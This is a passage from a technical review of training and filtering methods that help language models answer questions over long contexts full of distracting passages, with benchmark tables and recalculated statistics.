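With scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If all five answers are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method also limits how much a single update can change the model, and uses a small penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

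The simplest of the five rewards depends only on whether the answer is correct. The others also give credit for naming the gold passages, copying them in full, quoting from them, or producing reasoning that a second language model rates as good. The second model checks whether the reasoning is coherent and based on relevant passages, and whether the answer is correct.

### Inside the training domain

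The in-domain test uses three sets of questions from HELMET, with contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, allowing for small differences in wording. The scores are averages over all lengths.

| Reader | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 69.6 |
| Untrained, told which passages are gold | 72.2 | 70.7 | 85.8 | 76.2 |
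| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 51.4 | 40.3 | 76.1 | 55.9 |
| Reward: answer only | 81.1 | 67.7 | 92.1 | 80.3 |
| Reward: answer and passage numbers | 75.2 | 65.5 | 91.0 | 77.2 |
| Reward: answer, numbers and full passages | 67.9 | 56.9 | 85.8 | 70.2 |
| Reward: answer, numbers and quotations | 74.1 | 59.1 | 85.5 | 72.9 |
| Reward: answer and judged reasoning | 70.6 | 72.8 | 92.3 | 78.6 |

The answer-only reward gave the best average, 10.7 points above the untrained reader. The gain was 20 points on HotpotQA, the only set in the training data, and about six points on each of the other two. These gains are outside sampling error, given 300 test questions for HotpotQA and 600 for each of the others.

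The answer-only reader also beat the untrained reader that was told which passages were gold, by 80.3 to 76.2, so training must have improved more than the search for evidence. Some of the improvement may be in how the reader phrases its answers, because the reward uses the same lenient matching rule as the test. The comparison between the reader trained with judged reasoning and the untrained reader is even less controlled. Each trained reader got a prompt that matched its reward, so the judged-reasoning reader wrote out its reasoning at test time, and there is no score for the untrained reader with that prompt.

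Rewarding evidence as well as answers lowered the average, but this may be due to how Molfese and colleagues designed the reward. The reader received points for passage numbers only if its list was exactly right, so it got none for naming three of four gold passages. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave partial credit for overlap between the text a reader copied and the gold passages. Removing that reward lowered their reader's average over ten kinds of task from 71.3 to 65.5.

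#### What a filter would have added

HELMET's contexts already consist of retrieved passages, so Molfese and colleagues did not filter them again. They therefore have no filtered score to support their statement that some trained readers surpass RAG in-domain. However, the gold passages are present at every context length, so the score at 4,000 tokens roughly estimates what a reader would score if a filter cut 128,000 tokens to 4,000 without losing any evidence.

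| Reader | HotpotQA, 4,000 | HotpotQA, 128,000 | Natural Questions, 4,000 | Natural Questions, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.3 | 52.3 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Answer-only reward | 85.3 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 64.8 |

On HotpotQA, the trained reader with the full 128,000 tokens (74.3) does better than the untrained reader with this ideal filter (70.3), but the trained reader would also gain 11 points from the filter. The untrained reader scores 27.0 on HotpotQA with no passages. If both readers score the same when a filter drops the evidence, the break-even recall, above which filtering beats reading the full context, is 0.58 for the untrained reader and 0.81 for the trained one. On Natural Questions, where the score without passages is 32.5, the two thresholds are 0.79 and 0.86. All four thresholds are probably too low, because a real filter keeps the distractors that look most relevant.

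On TriviaQA, the trained reader's score rose with length, from 89.2 to 93.5, so a filter could only have hurt.

### Outside the training domain

The out-of-domain tests use long continuous documents. InfiniteBench has multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and summarization tasks, all on whole books. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on real documents of many kinds. The financial part of Loong requires reasoning over tables and numbers, and a language model grades the answers from 0 to 100.

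For the retrieval baseline, the same retriever split each document into 2,048-token chunks and passed the best ones to the untrained reader, up to a fixed total length. Molfese and colleagues use a 32,000-token limit in their main comparison and also report results for other limits.

| Reader and context | Books, multiple choice | Books, open questions | Books, summaries | LongBench v2 | Financial reports | Average |
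|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full | 72.0 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 32.0 | 49.9 | 43.0 |
| Answer-only reward, full | 70.3 | 38.2 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Judged reasoning, full | 72.5 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 58.8 | 45.3 |
| Untrained, filtered to 32,000 | 78.6 | 29.3 | 25.1 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| Untrained, filtered to 128,000 | 74.2 | 33.6 | 29.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 | 45.4 |

With the 32,000-token filter, retrieval scores higher than training on multiple choice (78.6 against 72.5) and LongBench v2 (38.0 against 32.6). Training scores higher on financial reports (58.8 against 47.8) and open questions (38.2 against 29.3), but no single trained reader achieves both margins. The reader with judged reasoning leads the filter by only 1.4 points on open questions.

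The choice of filter length also matters. Molfese and colleagues say they chose 32,000 tokens because it had the highest average, but their scores average 43.8 at that length, 44.7 at 64,000 and 45.4 at 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, retrieval matches the best trained readers on average. Training still leads on the same tasks, but its advantage shrinks from 11.0 to 4.1 points on financial reports and from 8.9 to 4.6 on open questions. The 32,000-token score on financial reports seems low by chance, since the filter scored 54.9 at 16,000 tokens and 52.8 at 64,000.

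Some of the remaining gaps are close to sampling error. On LongBench v2, the standard error is about 2.1 points, so the filter's 5.4-point lead is probably real. The multiple-choice scores on books are consistent with a test of 229 questions, which would give a standard error of about 2.8 points and make the 6.1-point lead borderline.

The result may also be specific to this model, which Molfese and colleagues chose from five candidates because retrieval helped it most clearly. Another candidate, GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M, scored 77.3 on the multiple-choice questions both with whole books and with its best filter. On the open questions with whole books, it scored 37.3 without any of this training, about as high as the trained Qwen reader.

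#### Isolated facts

Molfese and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the training, which rewarded finding a few isolated facts. They think this doesn't prepare a model for tasks that combine information from across a document, where retrieval keeps its advantage.

This explanation is doubtful because a filter, which discards most of the document, should do even worse on such tasks. If the multiple-choice questions needed the whole book, cutting it to 32,000 tokens would have lowered the score, but the score rose by 6.6 points. Summarization most clearly needs the whole text, and there the filter did lower the score, from 31.2 to 25.1, while training made almost no difference.

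In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with a different model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which they trained with GRPO on one kind of task at a time. The retrieval tasks involved finding a statement that shares no keywords with the question, or picking the right conversation from many near-identical ones.

| Training tasks | LongBench v2 | DocFinQA (financial reports) | AA-LCR (real documents) | GraphWalks (artificial) |
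|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 48.7 |
| Retrieval | 44.8 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 45.9 |
| Combining evidence | 42.8 | 48.9 | 35.0 | 50.3 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 44.7 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 50.1 |
| All three | 44.6 | 49.5 | 37.3 | 51.3 |

Training on retrieval tasks alone raised the LongBench v2 score as much as the full mixture did, so practice in finding isolated facts can improve results on that test. Retrieval-only training lowered two other scores, which gives some support to Molfese and colleagues' view, but one of them, AA-LCR, has only 100 questions, so its three-point drop could easily be chance. All three kinds of training raised the financial score by eight or nine points, so a gain on financial reports may not depend on learning to find evidence.

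The answer format could be a simpler explanation. Training used questions with short written answers, and the out-of-domain gains came on the two tests that ask for written answers, not on multiple choice or summaries. RecaLLM's gains were also uneven across tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the HELMET score on retrieved passages from 58.6 to 69.4, but the score on questions about long documents only from 33.2 to 35.5. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training data would be an easy way to test whether the answer format explains the pattern.

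### Better answers with almost the same attention

Molfese and colleagues expected training to direct the reader's attention to the relevant passages. To check this, they ranked the documents in each 32,000-token context by the total attention they received and compared that order with HELMET's relevance ranking. They used NDCG@10, which divides the relevance of each document in the top ten by log₂(rank + 1), adds the results, and divides the sum by the highest possible sum. If the only two relevant documents rank first and third, the score is (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63) = 0.92.

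The untrained reader's ranking score was 83.4 out of 100, and the trained readers scored between 83.6 and 84.1. The reader trained to quote had the highest ranking score, but its accuracy was among the lowest of the five. The answer-only reader's accuracy rose by 10.7 points, while its ranking score changed by 0.3.

Training also made little difference in a test with compressed memory. A reader stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and RetrievalAttention speeds up answering by using only those that receive the most attention. A reader that had learned to concentrate on the evidence should lose little from this. The untrained reader lost 16.1% of its out-of-domain score on average, and the trained readers lost between 13.9% and 15.2%.

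Molfese and colleagues conclude that the untrained reader already attends to the right passages and that training improves how it uses them. This is plausible, because a reader can give most of its attention to the gold passage and still take a date from the distractor next to it.

The measurements don't rule out other explanations, though. If HELMET's ranking gives credit to distractors that a retriever placed near the top, a reader that learned to ignore them would not score higher. The reported correlation between ranking and accuracy (−0.09) comes from only six readers. Attention totals can also hide changes in a few attention heads, the units within each layer that compute attention in parallel.

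In *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models*, Qiu, Embar and colleagues (2025) measured, for each attention head in Mistral-7B, how often the passages it attended to most were gold. Supervised fine-tuning increased the number of heads that retrieved gold passages, and the best heads retrieved them more often. Applying the same analysis to Molfese and colleagues' readers would show whether reinforcement learning has a similar effect.

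### A trained reader with a filter

Molfese and colleagues gave filtered documents only to the untrained reader. They did not test a trained reader with filtered documents, the combination that did best in Wu and colleagues' comparison. The HELMET scores at short lengths suggest that this combination would have done well.

Qiu and colleagues come closer to testing it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 25,000 examples and tested it on two benchmarks with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. LOFT surrounds the gold passages with random ones. Qiu and colleagues' own benchmark, ICR², uses passages that five retrievers returned for the question and answer together. What they call "vanilla RAG" is the untrained reader with the whole context, so the gains they report over it are gains over no filter. They did test real filters too, using re-rankers. These are some of the exact-match scores, in per cent:

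| Reader and context | LOFT, Natural Questions | LOFT, HotpotQA | ICR², Natural Questions | ICR², HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, full | 64 | 62 | 53 | 50 |
| Untrained, re-ranker's top 32 | 87 | 87 | 62 | 51 |
| Fine-tuned, full | 70 | 65 | 59 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned, filtered by its own attention | 78 | 76 | 64 | 67 |
| Untrained, gold only | 89 | 81 | 83 | 81 |

With random distractors, the filter beats fine-tuning by 17 and 22 points on the two datasets. With hard distractors, fine-tuning wins by 19 points on HotpotQA, and the two methods are close on Natural Questions. Each score comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of up to five points, so only the three large differences are clearly larger than the sampling error.

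The re-ranker's recall explains much of this pattern. On LOFT, its top eight passages contained 98 to 99% of the gold passages for these two sets of questions. On ICR²'s HotpotQA questions, even the top 32 contained only 82%, and the other passages it kept were the ones that looked most relevant. Filtering removed more than 80% of the passages there but barely changed the score. However, the training examples also came from ICR², so the benchmark with hard distractors was also the in-domain one. Fine-tuning might have done less well with hard distractors of an unfamiliar kind.

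The fourth row combines the two remedies. Qiu and colleagues first identified the attention heads best at finding gold passages. At test time, they kept only the passages those heads attended to most and had the fine-tuned reader answer again from the shorter context. This added 8 and 11 points on LOFT and changed the ICR² scores by +5 and −3. A trained reader can therefore still benefit from a filter, at least among random distractors. Qiu and colleagues did not try the re-ranker with the fine-tuned reader, although the re-ranker's strong results on LOFT made that a natural next step.

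They also trained a version that copies the relevant passages before it answers. When they blocked its attention to everything except those copies, its average score on ICR² stayed at 60%. Restricted this way, the model in effect does its own filtering and, like a separate filter, cannot recover a passage it missed.

### Why supervised fine-tuning helped one reader and hurt another

Supervised fine-tuning raised the scores of Qiu and colleagues' Mistral reader on six of seven tasks, by about seven points on average. When Molfese and colleagues followed the same approach with Qwen, scores fell by 13.7 points, and the fine-tuned reader did worse than the untrained one on every dataset and at every length.

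Unfamiliar test data can explain only part of the loss. Qiu and colleagues trained and tested on Natural Questions. Molfese and colleagues tested on it without training on it, and their reader had its largest loss there (20.8 points). But the reader also lost 9.6 points on HotpotQA, which was in its training data.

The starting models also differ, and Mistral had more to gain because it scored only about 50% with the full contexts. In earlier experiments, part of the benefit of fine-tuning came from learning how each dataset words its answers. Molfese and colleagues' lenient scoring accepts a long answer if it contains the right words, so a model gains little by learning to be brief, and its shorter answers may omit the right words that a longer one would have included by chance.

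Reinforcement learning may also do less damage because the model trains on its own answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a similar difference for Qwen3-4B with random documents as distractors: supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 40.6%, while reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised it by 6.8%.

The training settings are another possible cause. Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation questions. Molfese and colleagues give full settings for reinforcement learning but none for the supervised baseline. Too high a learning rate can easily damage a model that has already been extensively tuned.

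Settings can matter a great deal even with the same model and data. Two groups trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the same published set of 15,000 questions and tested it on FRAMES, whose questions combine several Wikipedia articles. The model's score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 for Xu and colleagues but fell from 76.7 to 75.8 in *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One supervised run with unknown settings is therefore weak evidence that supervised fine-tuning is the wrong method. Training the same reader at several learning rates would show how much of the 13.7-point loss remains.

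### Where the training distractors come from

The 15,000 questions come from *LoongRL*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the training task harder without changing the distracting documents. They hid the real question in the context, at the end of a chain of random identifiers that the model has to follow, and added other chains that lead to wrong questions. Training on ordinary questions with added distractors raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on five question sets from 48.9 to 66.2, and replacing some of those training questions with hidden ones raised it to 72.4. Most of the gain therefore came from practice with ordinary questions in long contexts.

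Lin and colleagues tested how the choice of distractors affects training. They wrote 2,815 questions that each require eight steps through linked Wikipedia articles, then recorded a search agent (a model that issues queries and opens pages) as it tried to answer them. Pages that the agent opened but did not cite became hard distractors, and pages that appeared in its search results but were never opened became easier ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on four versions of the data, all with the same questions and gold passages, using contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The middle column gives the share of distractors that mention a person, place or thing from the chain of reasoning.

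| Source of distractors | Distractors that mention a relevant entity | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 53.3 |
| Random documents | 1% | 55.7 |
| Results of a single search | 15% | 56.7 |
| Agent's pages, chosen at random | 42% | 57.4 |
| Agent's pages, opened ones first | 50% | 59.0 |

Each increase in distractor difficulty produced a better reader. Random documents produced 2.4 of the 5.7 points gained, and harder distractors added the other 3.3. The gain from the last step is the least certain, because nearly all of it comes from AA-LCR, where the score rose from 35.5 to 41.8, and scores fell slightly on two of the other four benchmarks. The versions also differ in the number of distractors, with about 11 per question from the single search and 22 from the agent's opened-first version. Lin and colleagues report the best of ten checkpoints for each version,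 which raises the scores of all the trained readers relative to the untrained one.

In all of these versions, Lin and colleagues gave correct answers an extra reward for mentioning the intermediate entities in the chain. Without that extra reward, the hardest distractors raised the average only from 53.3 to 53.7, a smaller gain than random distractors produced with it. Molfese and colleagues instead found that rewarding only the answer worked best, but most of their questions need only a few facts. On a question with eight steps, a reader can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, and an answer-only reward scores that attempt the same as one with sound reasoning.

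## Reasoning models given misleading context

Most of the readers discussed so far answer at once or after a short explanation. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, where it can compare passages and reject the irrelevant ones. *Lost in the Noise*, first released in January 2026, tested seven such models and found that distractors lowered their scores by up to 80%. The losses are large, but smaller than that figure suggests, and the remedies rank differently on question answering alone.

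### NoisyBench

The test, NoisyBench, uses 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets. Three of them test question answering over documents: MuSiQue, MultihopRAG, whose questions also combine facts from several documents, and SealQA, whose questions bring up conflicting or unhelpful results in a web search. The other eight cover mathematics, logic, science, social bias, self-preservation and customer-service tasks with tools. Each question appears in four conditions:

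- **Clean:** no added text.
- **Random documents:** 100 passages from an artificial test based on HotpotQA.
- **Random chat:** 20 unrelated conversations between people and a chatbot.
- **Hard distractors:** misleading text on the question's topic.

The hard distractors for the three question-answering sets come from the original datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the distractors for the other sets, much as another model did for Amiraz and colleagues, and the researchers discarded any that changed the answer or gave it away. The added text comes before the question and is usually longer than 12,000 tokens.

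One SealQA question asks who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often. Its context includes a forum post that names Taylor Swift as the record holder, with four wins. Much later in the context, a list credits the sound engineer Serban Ghenea with five.

With distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue. The score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b barely changed on MultihopRAG, so the evidence was very probably still in the context and Gemini failed to use it. Size explains only some of the differences between models. Among six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones generally lost less, but the two largest performed almost identically.

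The scoring makes Gemini's fall more striking. For datasets that normally use accuracy, the researchers used pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. They set k to 8 unless a dataset had its own convention. A model that gets two of ten answers right then scores 0.98 on that question. If MultihopRAG followed this rule, a score of 33.0 means that for about two-thirds of the questions even eight attempts were not enough.

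### Where the 80% comes from

The largest drop, 80.6%, belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, when it was given hard distractors. To average its scores on the eleven datasets, the researchers used the harmonic mean,

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ),

in which low scores count most. With hard distractors, the model's lowest score was 0.8. Its reciprocal is 1.25, and all eleven reciprocals add up to 1.74, so one dataset supplies 72% of the sum. The harmonic mean is 6.3. If that single score had been 8.0, the mean would have been 17.8. The ordinary averages are 48.5 without distractors and 26.8 with them, a drop of 45%.

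The 0.8 comes from a tool-use test, not question answering. The researchers scored tool use with a stricter measure, pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. A model that completes a task half the time will succeed four times in a row only about 6% of the time. The harmonic mean combines this very strict measure with a lenient one, and the strict one largely determines the result.

At least one printed average also seems to be wrong. The paper gives 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.7. Any percentage change based on that average would be wrong too. The averages for the 8B and 30B models with hard distractors match their rows.

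### Rewarding the right source

The researchers tried five remedies: prompting, context engineering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer, and reinforcement learning with an additional reward for finding the useful text, which they call the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE).

The training data, NoisyInstruct, combines questions on mathematics, code, science and other subjects with the same kinds of distractor as the test. Most of these questions come without documents, so a language model wrote a hint for each one to use in training in place of a gold passage. The hint is an encyclopedia-style passage that helps with the problem but does not state the answer.

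RARE then works as follows:

1. The model copies or paraphrases the text it finds useful and puts it between two markers.
2. A judge model compares the marked text with the hint or gold passage and awards 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not.
3. This score joins the usual rewards for a correct answer and a valid format.
4. GRPO compares the total rewards of several attempts at the same question.

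The experiment used three attempts per question. If all three reach the right answer but only one marks the right source, a reward for answers alone gives no training signal. Rewarding the source as much as the answer gives totals of 2, 1 and 1, and advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Training then favours the attempt that used the evidence over the two that may have relied on memory or luck.

### The remedies on question answering

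The next table gives ordinary averages with hard distractors, calculated from the individual scores. "Questions" means the three question-answering sets.

| Remedy | 8B, questions | 8B, all eleven | 30B, questions | 30B, all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 26.8 | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| Prompting | 17.1 | 33.2 | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.5 | 34.7 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Reward for answers | 36.1 | 39.7 | 51.4 | 50.8 |
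| Reward for answers and source (RARE) | 32.7 | 42.4 | 53.2 | 52.7 |

RARE has the best overall average for both models. For the 8B model, *Lost in the Noise* reports a 306% gain over no remedy, but that figure again uses the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean rises by 58%, and about half of that rise comes from the three tests of bias and self-preservation.

On question answering, most of the 8B model's gain comes from the reward for answers, and adding the source reward lowers the score by 3.4 points. The 30B model scores 1.9 points higher with RARE than with the answer-only reward, and 0.4 points higher than with prompting. None of these differences is reliable. The 8B model's MultihopRAG scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 questions and a standard error of up to five points on that dataset.

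The question-answering sets are also the better test of whether the training transfers, because their distractors came from other people's datasets. In the reasoning and alignment sets, the researchers made the hard distractors by the same procedure for training and testing. The source reward has no clear advantage on the question-answering sets. Molfese and colleagues' answer-only reward also did best in their long-context experiment.

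Prompting and context engineering required no training. The prompts told the model to find the relevant text first, while the three context-engineering methods rewrote the instructions or built up notes from earlier questions. They gave little benefit and sometimes dropped information the model needed. None of them is a filter in the usual sense. The comparison includes no retriever or re-ranker, which is a serious gap for anyone choosing between training and filtering, since even a weak retriever should remove most of 100 random documents.

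#### Why supervised fine-tuning failed

The 30B model scored 18 points lower on question answering after fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases abilities a model already had. Their training setup suggests two more specific causes. They cut training examples off at 8,192 tokens, while most distractors in the test exceed 12,000. If the training distractors were as long, many examples lost part of their text. They also used target outputs consisting of the useful reference and the answer, which could teach a reasoning model to shorten or skip its reasoning.

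The model report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) describes a more successful case. The developers tested the model on questions with no documents and with documents that did not contain the answer. The irrelevant documents lowered scores by 30 to 40%. After training on question-answering examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%. This base model had not yet been tuned to follow instructions or reason at length, so it had fewer trained abilities to lose. The test includes no gold passage, so the improvement is again in g, the accuracy without the evidence.

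### Does longer reasoning make distraction worse?

The researchers also compared short and long reasoning. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on MuSiQue and one of the tool-use tests, but less accurate on two other datasets. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they examined.

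*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that harder questions take longer reasoning, but that among answers to the same question, the correct ones are usually shorter. Harder questions also produce more mistakes, so the ranking method controls for difficulty by having every question contribute one answer to each length group.

The extra reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the mistakes. A model that begins with a wrong line of reasoning may write more because it keeps finding contradictions. The distractor would then cause both the length and the error, and stopping the model early would only produce a wrong answer sooner. Experimenters have to set the reasoning length, not just observe it, to distinguish between these explanations.

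In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ranked each model's answers by length, a method NoisyBench copies, and separately varied how much reasoning they asked for. In one task, the model has to count two objects, such as a cat and a dog, in a text that also contains irrelevant probabilities. With five such distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest, but it showed no such decline when the requested amount of reasoning varied. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined in both setups, from nearly 100% to between 85 and 90%. Longer reasoning can therefore cause errors in some models, while in others it mostly accompanies errors that have another cause.

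The counting task is artificial, but *SealQA* includes a similar test on real questions. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models did not reliably improve their accuracy, which often levelled off or fell early. This suggests that extra reasoning protects models poorly against noisy search results, but not that it does much harm.

Accuracy can also fall with longer reasoning when there are no distractors. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on ordinary mathematics problems, accuracy on a given problem first rises with reasoning length and then falls. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), reasoning length mattered mainly on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Distractors could strengthen the pattern by moving easy questions into this group. The change of direction on MuSiQue is harder to explain this way, but it would be more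 convincing if the amount of reasoning had been set in advance.

*Lost in the Noise* also reports that models write more and score lower when the distractor is more similar to the question. Difficulty could explain this, because the similarity groups contain different questions and types of distractor. The most similar group probably consists mostly of hard distractors, and the least similar group mostly of random text. Longer distractors went with slightly shorter answers, so distractor length is not the cause of the longer answers.

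#### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered questions over many documents better with thinking than without. They then sorted the cases where only the thinking version succeeded by why the other version had failed. It had not reconciled conflicting documents in 38.4% of these cases and had not picked out the most relevant document in 27.7%, while the rest had no clear cause.

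*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found the opposite for agents, with thinking models less robust than non-thinking ones in most scenarios. But it compares the two groups as wholes, so other differences between them could explain the result. The comparison of one model in two modes is better evidence that some reasoning helps a reader deal with distractors.

### Agents that trust their tools

In NoisyBench, tool-using agents did better than plain reasoning models when the context was clean but lost this advantage when it contained distractors. The researchers attribute this to agents relying too heavily on noisy tool output and building each step on the last.

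In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web and replaced the correct answer in the results with a plausible wrong one. The agents gave that wrong answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer about half the time.

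Thinking also helped here, lowering the rate from 81.9% to 63.1% for Qwen3-30B and from 75.7% to 57.7% for Qwen3-235B. However, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B sometimes adopted the false answer even when it had noticed a problem. Its reasoning had mentioned a conflict in about half of the searches where it made this error.

The interventions had small effects. An instruction to verify conflicting results with more searches lowered the average rate across six models from 75.4% to 70.0% without reducing accuracy on correct results. Telling the agents to compare results with their own knowledge lowered it further, to 67.6%, but reduced accuracy on correct results by 3.3 points. The best training method, which taught models to prefer answers that resisted the misleading context over answers that adopted it, reduced the rate by at most 4.7 points. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful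 resistance made gpt-oss-20B worse, raising its rate from 68.8% to 78.6%.

The experimenters altered every search result that contained the answer, so the agent had no gold passage to find and could rely only on its memory to contradict the search results. These conditions are harsher than those in an ordinary collection, where a distractor is usually true and the gold passage is often nearby.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, measured how much this matters. A typical question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The true but irrelevant context gives the wage a year later, and the false context gives that same figure for 2015. The table shows how often six open models chose the wrong figure on questions they could otherwise answer:

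| Context | Wrong figure chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| True, wrong date or subject | 29.3 |
| False | 75.4 |
| True, wrong date or subject, with the gold passage | 0.9 |
| False, with the gold passage | 21.0 |

When the gold passage was present, the true distractor did almost no harm. The false distractor still did harm, mostly when it came first (38.1%, against 3.9% when the gold passage came first). The contexts were single claims and the Qwen3 models had their thinking mode turned off, so the low figure of 0.9% may not hold for long documents. The difference between the distractors still matters because a filter or reader that judges relevance can reject a passage about the wrong year but not a false one about the right year.

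### Newer models

All seven models in NoisyBench date from 2025, and newer ones may be much harder to distract. The best evidence comes from *VELD-QA* (2026), a set of questions about long visual documents. *VELD-QA* compares each model's score when given only the gold pages with its score when given a retriever's top three pages. It also examines separately the cases where those three pages included all the gold ones, so that the extra pages were the main remaining difference.

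| Model | Points lost although all gold pages were present |
|---|---|
| Claude models and GPT-6 Astra | 1.9 to 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost a lot of accuracy in NoisyBench, does badly here with only a page or two of extra material. In 87% of the two Gemini models' errors of this kind, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Missing evidence is now the larger problem for the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, which lost 35 to 39 points when the retriever missed a gold page, roughly ten times as much as they lost to distraction. For models like these, a filter that removes distractors can improve accuracy only slightly and could reduce it much more if it also drops evidence, at least when the context is only a few pages long.

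Two other tests of recent models suggest the same thing, but they are less like question answering with hard distractors. In *QMFOL* (2026), which adds up to 20 distractors to logic problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort lost less accuracy than most of the other models. *GraphNIAH* (2026) hid information about networks in very long contexts and varied whether the surrounding text was essays, code, Wikipedia articles or another type. The type of text had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.8 Flash, but none of it offered a plausible wrong answer. Models such as GPT-6 Astra have not been tested on NoisyBench's long contexts and hard distractors.

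## How many distractors a filter must remove

Few filters catch every distractor, so their value depends on how much accuracy returns when only some are removed. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of hard distractors in contexts of fixed length and found that the first tenth caused most of the loss in accuracy. This suggests that removing half of the hard distractors would recover less than half of the loss, and that a filter has to remove nearly all of them to recover most of it. Gao and colleagues also conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context, but their scores support this less well.

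### A steep loss at the start

Each context holds the gold passage and enough distractors to reach a set length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. A share p of the distractors are hard, meaning they come from a BM25 search for the question. GPT-4o-mini removed any of these that gave the answer, even in other words. The other distractors are either random Wikipedia passages or filler made of a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky. All passages have roughly 100 to 150 tokens and appear in random order.

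The questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, with 200 for each combination of dataset, length and share. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers, because simple text matching had wrongly rejected 18% of the responses in a HotpotQA sample. These are the scores with 128,000 tokens and filler, averaged over the four datasets, by share of hard distractors:

| Reader | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
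|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.1 | 39.9 | 37.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 27.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9 | 63.0 | 53.3 | 43.6 | 42.1 | 34.1 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.8 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 78.4 |

To measure how much of the loss comes early, Gao and colleagues use

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%).

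If the loss followed a straight line, the ratio would be 0.10. The averages above give ratios of 0.74, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.44, so the loss is least concentrated at the start for the largest reader. The paper gives a ratio of 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions as an example, but that reader's printed scores (68.0, 45.5 and 32.5) give 0.63. The ratio for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.58, and both values are far above 0.10.

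The table, read from right to left, shows what a filter would recover if filler replaced the passages it removed. Llama-3.1-8B loses 20.6 points in total. Cutting the hard share from 100% to 40% recovers 1.9 of them, to 10% recovers 4.9, and to 1% recovers 17.0. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the same cuts recover 4.1, 9.1 and 12.9 of the 16.4 points lost. Each average has a standard error of about one or two points.

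A context of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 passages, so the "first drop" at 10% comes from about 100 hard distractors, and even 1% is about ten. In the shortest contexts, 10% is only about three passages and causes a smaller share of the total loss. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's average falls from 92.1 to 89.3 with the first 10% and to 82.1 with 100%, a drop ratio of 0.29.

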